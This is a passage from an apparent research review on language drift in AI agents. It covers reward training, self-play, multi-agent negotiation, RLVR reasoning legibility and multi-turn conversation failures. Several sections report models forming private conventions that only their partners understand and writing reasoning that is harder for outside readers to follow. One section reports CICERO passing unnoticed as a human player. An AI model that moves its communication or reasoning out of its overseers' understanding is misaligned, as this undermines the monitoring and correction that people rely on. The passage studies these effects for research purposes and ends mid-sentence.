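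A toy game shows how orders can lose their meaning. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor sends the correct order and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor obeys. Training on the reward changes them at the rates

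$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt} = \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \theta_I - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the executor obeys 60% of the time, but the instructor initially sends the correct order only 30% of the time. The executor's rate is −0.2, so it learns to disobey. The instructor's rate is +0.1, so it learns to send correct orders, but too slowly. Eventually the instructor always sends the wrong order, the executor always does the opposite, and the two win every game. This happens whenever $\theta_I + \theta_E$ starts below 1.

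Adding a second instructor can prevent this drift. It has the same initial habits as the first but plays a game in which blue is correct for the triangle and red for the square, so the orders that are usually wrong in the first game are usually right in the second. At first, one game pushes the executor to disobey and the other pushes it equally hard to obey, so its behavior doesn't change. Meanwhile, both instructors learn how it already responds to the words, after which both games reward obedience. Jacob and colleagues proved that an executor that starts out obeying more than 50% of the time never drifts in this setup. The proof depends on the two games being exact opposites and on each agent having a single adjustable number.

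In the strategy game, one executor trained with three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which. The executors were then paired with unfamiliar instructors. An executor that had kept the ordinary meanings of the orders should still win.

| Unfamiliar instructor | One task (% won) | One task, three times as long | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on human games | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
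| Trained under rules D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained under rules E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
| Trained under rules F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

The three-task executor's win rate is 12 to 15 points higher than that of the single-task executor in the first column, but it also played three times as many games. In the middle column, the single-task executor played as many games as the three-task one, and the gap shrinks to between 1.5 and 4.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from more practice.

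Jacob and colleagues also gave the executors random orders to build particular units and recorded what they built. For each type of unit, they calculated the probability that the executor built a different one. These probabilities added up to 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the three-task executor. A total of zero would mean that the executor always built the unit named in the order.

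Training on several tasks can't prevent a change of meaning that helps in all of them. In the original rules, spearmen are slightly stronger overall than swordsmen, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen may win more often. Training with different rules discourages this only if the substitution makes the executor win less often under those rules. The agents also had only 2 to 3 million weights each, about 4,000 times fewer than the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained.

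### Several partners

A private code is also less useful to an agent that has to talk to many others. *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a questioner that had to work out what a hidden photograph looked like and an answerer that could see it. Both agents were small recurrent networks that first learned from human conversations. They then trained together and received a reward each time an exchange brought the questioner's estimate closer to the photograph.

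A single questioner and answerer soon produced garbled exchanges. For example, the questioner asked "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", and the answerer replied "you couldn't be late teens, his". The researchers then tried one questioner with three answerers, and three questioners with one answerer, choosing a pair at random for each batch of photographs. They asked 61 people to rank the conversations from 1 (best) to 4.

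| Training | Question relevance | Question grammar | Answer relevance | Answer grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 1.97 | 2.16 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| One pair | 3.57 | 3.67 | 3.77 | 3.75 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.84 | 1.98 |

Agents with several partners wrote about as well as they had before the reward training, and identified the photographs about as well as the single pair did.

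Some of this may reflect less training. The three groups trained for the same total time, so each of the three interchangeable agents took part in only about a third of the conversations and had less opportunity to drift. Training a single pair for a third as long would help separate the two effects.

The people in this study judged the text but never played the game, so their rankings can't reveal a convention like the one about Mike's hat. A whole group can still adopt the same code even when agents have several partners. For example, one answerer that talks to three questioners could teach all of them that "yes" means the photograph is dark.

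Training agents with partners that are both varied and frozen should make private meanings harder to develop. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods in a cooking game where agents coordinate through their actions, without words. Agents that had trained together succeeded in 100% of games with their own partners and 18.75% with new ones. Some pairs failed even when both agents had learned to make the same dish. When agents instead trained against a set of frozen partners, their success rate fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points with new partners. The paper's proof that private signals can't arise requires the first set of partners to have none, so the researchers programmed those partners by hand. In a language game, the first partners would have to be people or models that had learned only from human text.

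## Reward training and self-play in large language models

The agents in the picture and translation games were small networks with limited English. Current language models are already fluent when reward training begins, and developers often add a constraint that keeps the training from moving them far from an earlier version. Both differences should make the failure seen in those games less likely. In the few similar experiments with large models, the models have mostly kept writing English, but some have still developed private conventions or used words without their usual meaning.

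### What a KL penalty allows

The usual restraint is the KL penalty against a reference model. If $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $r(m)$ the reward for message $m$, the training program tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_m \pi(m)\,r(m) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model has a simple form:

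$$\pi^*(m) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\,e^{r(m)/\lambda}$$

Each message keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z$ makes the results add up to 1. To see why this is the best, solve the second formula for $r(m)$ and put the result into the first, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so $J$ is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

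Suppose an agent can write a message plainly or in a kind of code. The reference model writes the plain message with probability 0.7 and the coded one with probability 0.3, but the coded message gets a reward of 2 and the plain message gets a reward of only 1.

| $\lambda$ | Plain: $0.7\,e^{1/\lambda}$ | Code: $0.3\,e^{2/\lambda}$ | Share of code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.448 | 34 |
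| 1 | 1.90 | 2.22 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 104 | 6,608 | 98 |

With a strong penalty, the code barely gains on its original 30%. With a weak one, it takes over.

The starting probability matters as much as the penalty. If the reference model used the code only once in a million messages, the share at $\lambda = 0.2$ would be about 0.015% instead of 98%, and the code would become the more common wording only if $\lambda$ fell below about 0.07. A model that almost never writes gibberish is therefore much better protected against drifting into the code than one that often does. This protection weakens if the partner is also learning, because the reward for the code rises as the partner learns to understand it.

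The penalty does little to stop agents from giving ordinary sentences private meanings. Suppose two true captions fit a picture and the reference model sends each half the time. A speaker that always sends the first for dark pictures and the second for bright ones has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the reference model. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.07 points of reward. If the rewards are 1 and −1 and the convention lets the listener pick correctly every time instead of guessing, the average reward before the penalty rises by a full point.

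### Plans from self-play, words from people

One way to protect an agent's language from the effects of reward training is to use the reward to train only other parts of the agent. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) did this with CICERO, a Meta agent described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, so a player needs allies who understand and trust its messages.

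CICERO's planning program predicts what the other players will do and chooses moves for CICERO. It passes these moves to a language model with 2.7 billion weights, which writes a message to fit them. For example, if the plan is to move into Bulgaria with a neighbour's help, the model might write a request for support there. The model learned to write from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in online games.

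The planning program uses the same trade-off as the KL penalty. At each step of its calculation, it gives player $i$'s action $a$ the probability

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau_i$ is a model of how people play and $Q_i(a)$ is the action's expected value. The researchers improved the estimates of value through self-play, with the model of human play fixed as an anchor. These practice games contained no conversation, which would have been extremely expensive to simulate. The reward therefore shaped CICERO's plans, while its wording came from imitating people.

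The anchor also mattered for choosing moves. In Diplomacy without messages, an earlier self-play agent had reached superhuman strength with two players but did poorly in games with several people because it hadn't learned what human allies expect.

CICERO played 40 anonymous games against 82 people and scored 25.8% on average, compared with their 12.4%. One player said afterwards that they suspected an account was a bot, but no player gave any sign of noticing in their messages during the games. The five-minute negotiation periods probably helped hide its mistakes.

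The model learned to imitate people but still wrote some nonsensical messages, so the researchers needed a series of filters, including 16 classifiers that caught 83% of nonsense messages in a small test. They also warn that a short or incoherent message makes the model more likely to write another, since it imitates its own earlier messages. Not using the reward to train the model's wording prevents one kind of drift, but the model can still drift because of messages already in its context.

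### Other ways to stay near the starting point

In *self-play fine-tuning*, or SPIN, the two players are successive versions of one model, and they don't converse. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a set of prompts and good responses. The old version, $p_t$, writes its own response $y'$ to each prompt $x$. The new version, $p_\theta$, then learns to prefer the response $y$ from the data, by minimizing the average of

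$$\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)}\right), \qquad \ell(s) = \log(1 + e^{-s})$$

Before training, the two versions are the same, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If $\lambda$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of $y$ and halves that of $y'$, the loss falls to log 1.25, or 0.22. The new version then replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

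Under ideal conditions, each round gives

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

This is the solution from the previous section, with the reward replaced by the logarithm of the ratio in brackets. If a plain wording appears 90% of the time in the data and 60% of the time in the model's output, and $\lambda$ is 2, it appears about 79% of the time in the next version's output. The changes stop once the model matches the data, because the ratio is then 1, whereas a task reward has no such stopping point.

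SPIN raised a model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, with smaller gains in each successive round. Chen and colleagues describe the target responses as human, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues they come from. SPIN trains a model to match its dataset, whether or not people wrote it. If the dataset consisted of agent conversations that had drifted, SPIN would train the model to drift too. It also gives the model no way to learn to do a task better than the responses in the dataset do.

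*Elastic Reset*, a method from 2023, changes the model's weights directly and leaves the reward unchanged. The training program keeps a running average of the weights. At intervals, it resets the model to this average and the average to the original model. Suppose one weight started at 0 and has reached 10, while its average has reached 6. After the reset, the weight is 6 and the average is 0. The model keeps part of what it has learned, and the next reset pulls it back towards the start again. In a small translation game, this gave higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The method also worked for a chatbot with 7 billion weights.

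Some newer methods also update the reference model. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) do this throughout training to prevent the loss of quality that occurs when a model strays too far from its reference. But updating the reference can let the model move further from the original language. If each round of training reaches the ideal solution and its result becomes the next reference, then after $n$ rounds the model is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(m)\,e^{n\,r(m)/\lambda}$, as if the penalty had been $n$ times weaker. In the example above, a penalty of 5 would hold the code to 34% in the first round but allow 54% after five rounds and 98% after twenty-five. A developer who updates the reference should therefore also measure the distance from the original model.

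### Self-play in negotiation

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) is the closest modern counterpart to the early experiments. It reuses Facebook's negotiation game, in which two agents divide books, hats and balls. Liao, Tomlin and Klein trained GPT-3.5 on the game, using no human examples in most runs.

In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games. The program kept every dialogue in which the agent scored above average, trained the model to imitate those dialogues and started again, for up to ten rounds. Researchers call this *filtered behaviour cloning*. If an agent's own items were worth $X$ and its partner's $Y$, its reward was

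$$R = X + wY$$

The game is cooperative when $w = 1$, the original mixed game when $w = 0$, and zero-sum when $w = -1$. After talking, each agent privately submitted a list of the items it would take. If the two lists didn't add up to the full set, both scored zero.

The untrained model reached an agreement with itself in only 6.8% of games. It invented items and broke the rules for submitting lists. Liao and colleagues tested the trained models against copies of themselves and against people, collecting 1,175 games with people.

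| Game | Partner | Score before | Best score | Agreement before (%) | Agreement after ten rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 96.4 |
| Mixed | Human | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 76.5 |
| Cooperative | Own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 91.0 |
| Cooperative | Human | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7 | 64.0 |

The trained models were far better partners for people, so people could still understand their language, however training had changed it. But the improvement came mainly from learning the rules. When the researchers left out mixed games that ended without an agreement, scores with people no longer rose with training (correlation −0.04). A model that fails nine games in ten at first can improve a lot even if its messages get slightly worse.

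After training, conversations in the mixed game were shorter and used fewer different words. In the cooperative game they were much longer, probably because sharing every detail helps when both agents want the same thing. The share of messages that GPT-4 judged to contain false or contradictory statements fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one.

Longer messages seem to have hurt cooperation with people, some of whom didn't read them to the end. Liao and colleagues mention that the cooperative score peaked and began to fall before the tenth round. Their other figures suggest a substantial fall, from 11.6 to at most about 9.6 after ten rounds, since players reached agreement in 64% of games and even perfect cooperation averages only 15 points a game.

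A similar gap appeared in another set of runs, where the model first learned from games played by GPT-4 and then trained through self-play. In the mixed game, its score with people rose from 4.2 to 5.8 over two rounds and dropped to 3.6 in the third, while its score with a copy of itself stayed between 5.5 and 5.8. This could be chance, since Liao and colleagues give no margins of error, but it could also happen if the agents were adapting to each other in ways that made them worse at playing with people.

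### A private convention under strict competition

When one agent's gain was the other's loss, the model learned a convention that worked only with itself. It listed the items its opponent should take instead of the items it would take.

Suppose there are three books, two hats and one ball, and the agents agree that the first will take the books and the second everything else. The first should list three books, and the second two hats and a ball. If each lists the other's items, the lists still add up to the full set, and the game counts as an agreement. If only the first lists the other's items, both lists contain the hats and the ball and neither contains the books, so they don't add up to the full set. In preliminary tests with people, about 95% of games ended without an agreement. The model did no better against GPT-4 than it had before training.

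The words in such a list are ordinary English, but the trained pair uses them with different meanings. Liao and colleagues blame the small number of successful games. The model had few examples to imitate, and some of those had succeeded for the wrong reason.

This kind of convention may have taken hold when gibberish did not because it was more common to begin with. Suppose a habit doubles an agent's chance of passing the filter, and training reproduces the surviving games exactly. The odds of the habit then double each round. After ten rounds, a habit that started in 1% of games would appear in 91%, while one that started in one game in a million would appear in 0.1%. Swapping "mine" and "yours" is an easy mistake for a model that often misreads the rules, so it was probably fairly common at the start, while gibberish would have been much rarer.

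Liao and colleagues suggest other reasons why their cooperative and mixed runs avoided the old failure. Ten rounds may be too few for the agents to overfit to each other. A large model may also behave more like a population of partners than a single partner, because it has learned from the writing of many people.

### Drift in a model's own reasoning

Developers now apply reward training on a large scale to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, just as the translation reward didn't depend on the English.

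Some of this reasoning has become hard to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes a fragment from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the sentence "Ear illusions." The paper tries to show when such drift can occur, first with three theorems and then with small models.

Their measure of drift compares the model with an ideal distribution of human writing. For a question $x$, it looks at the reasoning and the answer together:

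$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Sullivan and Koller's measure puts the human distribution first, whereas the KL penalty puts the model first. Their measure is therefore large when the model almost never writes things that people sometimes write.

The theorems model a training run as a series of versions of the model:

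1. Under RLVR, drift has no upper limit. The proof imagines a model that moves step by step towards always writing the least human reasoning possible, followed by the most likely correct answer. Its reward never falls along the way.
2. Under supervised training on a fixed dataset, drift does have a limit. The model has to keep giving some probability to everything in the data, and the proof assumes that the data include every possible text, if only very rarely.
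3. For any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward.

The first theorem shows that extreme drift is compatible with a rising reward, but not that training will lead to it. Sullivan and Koller point out that a supervised training run could even drift further than an RLVR run. They suspect that drift occurs when a task requires behaviour that is new to the model, because a model that can already do the task only has to make its existing behaviour more reliable.

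### Testing small models on arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller tested this idea with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times on worked solutions.

They measured how easily other models could follow the reasoning. A program cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small chat models, which never saw the question, then guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted as right if it matched the original model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative number means the reasoning from RLVR was harder to follow than that from supervised training. The last column compares versions with similar accuracy.

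| Model | Accuracy before (%) | After RLVR (%) | After supervised training (%) | Legibility difference | At similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61 | 79 | 63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems but tended to invent another question afterward. About two thirds of its improvement in reward came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning became less legible than it did under supervised training. This fits the hypothesis, but Qwen was the only model that could already do the task, and it also differs from the others in size and earlier training, so those differences could also explain the result.

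The differences are areas between two curves, not percentages. Their scale isn't clear from the paper, so they are better evidence of direction than of size.

The experiment also doesn't show that RLVR made the reasoning less legible, because Sullivan and Koller compare the two kinds of trained model only with each other, not with the models before training. Imitating worked solutions may have made the supervised models' reasoning easier to follow, while RLVR may have changed legibility little. Scoring the untrained models in the same way would show whether RLVR reduced legibility.

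Legibility in this sense also depends on how early in the reasoning a reader can work out the answer. Clear reasoning with the decisive calculation in its last sentence would score poorly, because the readers never saw the last tenth of the text.

The printed examples show a milder failure than "table table table". One question asks how many friends Lily and Amy have together if Lily has 50 and Amy has 20 more. After RLVR, Gemma wrote that Lily's total is "50 + 50 = 100 friends", then added 20 and correctly answered 120. The arithmetic works because the total is twice 50 plus 20, but Lily has 50 friends, not 100. In another example, Llama called the price of grooming a dog "the total cost of the dog" but still ended with the right price. These sentences are fluent but have the wrong meaning, so they are closer to semantic drift than structural drift.

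These experiments used only one agent, but in a sense the model was its own partner, because it used the reasoning to produce the answer and training adjusted both together. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with text from a different problem, the model gave its original answer a lower probability in every comparison.

Sullivan and Koller also had models from separate runs read each other's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR understood each other less well than those with supervised training did, while Qwen models trained with RLVR understood each other better. The Llama and Gemma RLVR runs seem to have drifted in different directions, as separate pairs of agents did in the early language games.

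### Whether limiting drift must limit reward

Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift grows even when a model only becomes more certain of its answer. Their third theorem is correct, but it therefore doesn't support their conclusion that developers will have to accept increasing drift to keep improving models with RLVR.

Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people write. If the model gives the correct answer with probability $q$ and there is one possible wrong answer, its drift is

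$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{q} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{1-q}$$

The model's reasoning is word for word the same at every value of $q$, but the drift rises from zero at $q = 0.9$ to 0.14 at 0.99, 0.60 at 0.9999 and 1.06 at 0.999999, and it grows without bound as $q$ approaches 1.

The proof of the theorem relies on this effect. People sometimes give wrong answers, but the ideal model gives wrong answers zero probability, so its drift is infinite however it writes. The theorem also doesn't show how much limiting drift would reduce the reward. In the example, raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.9999 to 0.999999 adds about 0.46 to the drift and 0.0001 to the expected reward.

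Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce the result. But they argue that if a model writes the flawed reasoning people usually write for a problem and then gives the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. However, a model could also write correct reasoning that people seldom produce. Many more people can follow the proof of a hard theorem than can find it, and the measure would count a shift from common mistakes to such a rare, clear proof as drift.

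Keeping reasoning readable lowers the reward only if unreadable reasoning earns more. In the example of plain wording and code, a strong penalty lowers the expected reward from 1.98 to 1.34 because the code earns more reward than the plain wording. If both earned 2, keeping the plain wording would not lower the reward.

Some evidence from larger models suggests that keeping their reasoning readable can lower performance. Sullivan and Koller cite a report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed languages in its reasoning, and that penalizing this made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. They also cite a study in which removing the illegible parts of models' reasoning made their answers considerably worse. This shows that the models were using those parts, but not that readable text couldn't have served the same purpose. Sullivan and Koller ran no experiment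 on the third theorem themselves.

### Language model agents trained together

Researchers have also begun to use reinforcement learning to train language model agents together. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) used a version of the game Among Us, in which crewmates try to identify an imposter among them. Unlike CICERO's developers, they let the reward change the messages directly and used no human conversations from the game.

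The crewmates were trained to listen and to speak. To train listening, each crewmate was asked after every message who the imposter was and then trained on the correct answer. To train speaking, each crewmate was rewarded according to how its messages changed the other crewmates' beliefs. For example, if a message raised the average probability they assigned to the true imposter from 30% to 50%, the speaker would be rewarded for the increase.

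As in the translation game, the speaker's reward depends on how well the listeners do, so any signal that helps them identify the imposter raises that reward, whatever the signal ordinarily means.

The agents nevertheless used tactics familiar from human games, such as accusing a suspect and offering evidence. They won twice as often as agents trained with standard reinforcement learning. Their messages probably stayed recognizable partly because they started from a pretrained language model. However, win rates don't measure whether an accusation also carried a private meaning. For example, "I saw Green in the left room" could be ordinary evidence or a signal that the crewmates had learned to interpret differently.

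In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. After training on all three, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights improved its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Their training objective contains no KL penalty.

The agents had less opportunity to develop a shared code in these games. The program extracts a move from each response, and only the move changes the state of the game, so the reasoning isn't a message to the opponent. The games are also strictly competitive, which gives an agent no reason to help its opponent understand it.

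The reasoning was still vulnerable, but it disappeared instead of turning into a code. When Liu and colleagues omitted one part of their method, the model began to leave its reasoning empty after about 200 steps, which they call *thinking collapse*. That part keeps a separate running average of the reward, $b$, for each role in each game and trains the model on the difference:

$$A = R - b$$

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. For the second player, who averages −0.4, a win counts as 1.4 and a loss as −0.6. The model then gets credit for playing well rather than for the luck of going first. This made training more stable, and the model kept reasoning.

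Liu and colleagues identified familiar methods in the model's reasoning, such as working through cases and calculating expected values, so at least some of it remained readable. But their main results are game and benchmark scores, and garbled reasoning that led to the right answer would count as a success.

Swapping partners between training runs would be an easy way to look for private conventions in systems like these. If crewmates from one run win less often when they play with crewmates from another, their messages probably depend on habits each group developed in training. Games with human partners would be a stronger test, because two groups that started from the same model could share a habit that people don't have.

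## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the seven cases. In the first four, the models' weights stay fixed and only the text in their contexts changes, while in the last three, training changes the weights.

| Case | What changes | What pushes the exchange | What degrades | What hides it | How soon it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Context | A prompt to improve the answer, and ready agreement | Correctness | No answer key, and messages stay on topic | Mostly in the second round |
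| Taking the partner's role | Context | The partner's wording, perhaps assistant training | The agent's role | The deal goes through | Around turn 8, near the close |
| Open-ended talk | Context | Each agent's response to the other's tone | Variety, and any task | Messages stay fluent and friendly | By turn 30 in most Claude Opus 4 runs |
| Relay | Context | Each model's habits, and what it leaves out | Facts and requirements | Each text reads well by itself | From the first hand-off |
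| Translation game | Weights | Reward for good German | English grammar and word meanings | A rising task score | Within thousands of training steps |
| Picture game | Weights | Reward for the right picture | Meaning for outsiders | Captions can be fluent and true | Measured only after training |
| Large models | Weights | Reward for points or right answers | Shared conventions, sense of the reasoning | Fluent English and right answers | Within ten rounds of self-play |

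### Several mechanisms under one name

The trained agents drift because their reward doesn't depend on some part of the language, so a change can persist through training without earning a higher reward. In the translation game, the speakers that stayed closest to English also produced the best German.

Fixed agents receive no reward during a conversation, so their messages are not selected for what they achieve. They drift in response to the text itself, such as a request to improve an answer that was already right or a compliment that prompts another. The two kinds of drift therefore tend to look different. During training, the task score can rise while the language gets worse, whereas in the debates the score fell while the language stayed fine.

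Drift in relays needs a third explanation, because the last agent may never receive a detail it needs. The debating agents saw the whole question in every round and still abandoned correct answers. Showing every agent the original text would therefore help a relay but not a debate.

All seven cases lack an outside reference, meaning something beyond the exchange that can compare the output with the original and reject it. The debaters compared each solution with the previous one. Only the hotel's agent could notice the customer's agent changing sides, and its goal was to get the booking. In the translation game, the listener learned to interpret whatever the speaker sent.

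Losses shrank when researchers supplied such a reference. An answer key that protected correct responses made debate more accurate than voting, and training with a fixed listener usually made a speaker easier for people to understand. But a reference protects only the qualities it measures. The KL penalty kept messages in the picture game fairly fluent, yet people still understood them less well than the untrained captioner's. The lack of a reference explains why a change persists, but not why it starts or why it goes in one direction, which depend on the mechanism.

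### Whether it takes two agents

A single model can also lose its way in a conversation, even when the other party does nothing but supply correct information. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by cutting complete instructions into pieces, which they call *shards*. (Philippe Laban also led the document-editing study described earlier.)

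In one of their arithmetic problems, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the divided version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add the rate, the target and the melting, one at a time. A model that answers before the message about melting will give three hours instead of the correct five, and the wrong answer then stays in the conversation.

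The researchers split about 600 instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks: writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, arithmetic, describing tables and summarizing documents. They ran each instruction ten times with each of 15 models, in three formats, producing more than 200,000 conversations. In most tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message.

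On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns than when they got the original instruction. The paper's introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match its own results table. With all the pieces in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the longer conversations, because the model could answer several times and the researchers counted its best attempt.

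Length also explains little. In the conference version, Laban and colleagues note that every task fitted within 20,000 tokens and most within 8,000. In a smaller test with 31 instructions, two models did much worse even when the information was split across just two messages. Having several turns isn't enough to lower scores either. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored no lower when they translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time. Each new pair of sentences could be translated on its own, whereas the detail about the melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

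### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues separate a model's ability from its reliability by comparing repeated runs of the same instruction. If $S$ is the set of scores from those runs, then

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

*Aptitude*, $A$, is the score in a good run. *Unreliability*, $U$, is the gap between a good run and a poor one. Averaged over the 15 models, the published scores for a good run were 76 with the full instruction and 65 with the divided one. Scores for a poor run fell much further, from 53 to 15. Unreliability roughly doubled, from 24 points to 50.

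The safer reading of this result is that models can usually still find the right answer, but whether they do depends more on luck. The result doesn't quite mean that they kept their ability and lost only their consistency, because on four of the tasks each run scores either 0 or 100. Suppose a model used to solve a problem every time and now solves it in five runs out of ten. Its good run still scores 100 and its poor run now scores 0, so its measured aptitude doesn't change and its measured reliability falls as far as it can, even though the model now fails half the time.

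Early guesses seem to cause much of the decline in performance. In the coding and arithmetic tasks, models scored 31 on average if they first proposed an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64 if they waited until the last fifth. The comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a correct answer ends the conversation, so a correct early attempt could be counted as a late one. The answers also grew longer as the models revised them. Even correct programs were 27% longer than those written from the full instruction, which suggests that the models were patching old attempts instead of starting again.

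### What a recap recovers

Two further formats tested whether repeating the user's information would help. The table gives average scores on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
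| Each turn repeats all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. Repeating the earlier pieces at every turn recovered 18% of it for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini.

The recap results also show that the earlier conversation itself hurts performance. GPT-4o failed 40.9% of the time when it got one piece per turn, and the recap fixed 43% of those failures. In a fresh conversation with all the pieces in one message, it failed 9.1% of the time, so a fresh start would have fixed at least 78% of them. The model has the same information in both cases, but after a recap its old answers are still in its context.

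Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model's ability is intact and that it gets lost because it misunderstands what users mean. This explanation fits the early guesses well but the recap less well, because a message that states every requirement should clear up such a misunderstanding.

Reducing randomness had kept the translation relays more accurate, but it didn't solve this problem. Unreliability stayed around 30 points even with both the model and the simulated user at a temperature of zero. Newer models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

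### Which failures a single model also shows

Of the seven failures, the loss of facts in a relay most clearly doesn't need a second agent. One model, called repeatedly with an empty history, garbled the lorry story, and models working alone damaged the documents they edited. In both cases, the model was working from its own earlier output instead of a partner's message.

Like the debaters, a single model tends to build on the latest answer. This led the debaters to abandon right answers, but it led the models in the divided conversations to keep wrong ones. The test of divided conversations could hardly have shown a model abandoning a right answer, because it stopped as soon as one appeared.

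A model needs a partner to take on a partner's role, but it can lose its own role without adopting another, as the simulated students did. Whether open-ended talk drifts without a partner is unknown, because the researchers who connected two base models never let one continue alone.

In the trained cases, something has to respond to the messages, but it doesn't have to learn. A speaker trained against a fixed listener still found nonsense words that produced the right answer. In the arithmetic reasoning experiments, a single model both wrote the reasoning and used it.

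Drift therefore seldom requires a second agent. The second agent may contribute mainly by replacing a person who would have objected and by adding its own habits.

### Whether drift builds up or levels off

If each message moved an agent a little further from its goal, long conversations would always end badly. Dongre and colleagues propose that drift settles at a level instead. They write the divergence at the next turn as

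$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

where $D_t$ is the divergence from the reference model at turn $t$, $g$ is the agent's own tendency to move closer or further away, $\eta_t$ is random variation and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g$ is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high, the conversation will hover around the level where the expected change is zero.

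In one test, a model had to rewrite a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone, over eight turns, while new instructions pushed it towards a chattier style. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a benchmark of shopping and airline conversations. Divergence fluctuated in both tests but didn't keep rising.

To estimate the level, they fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

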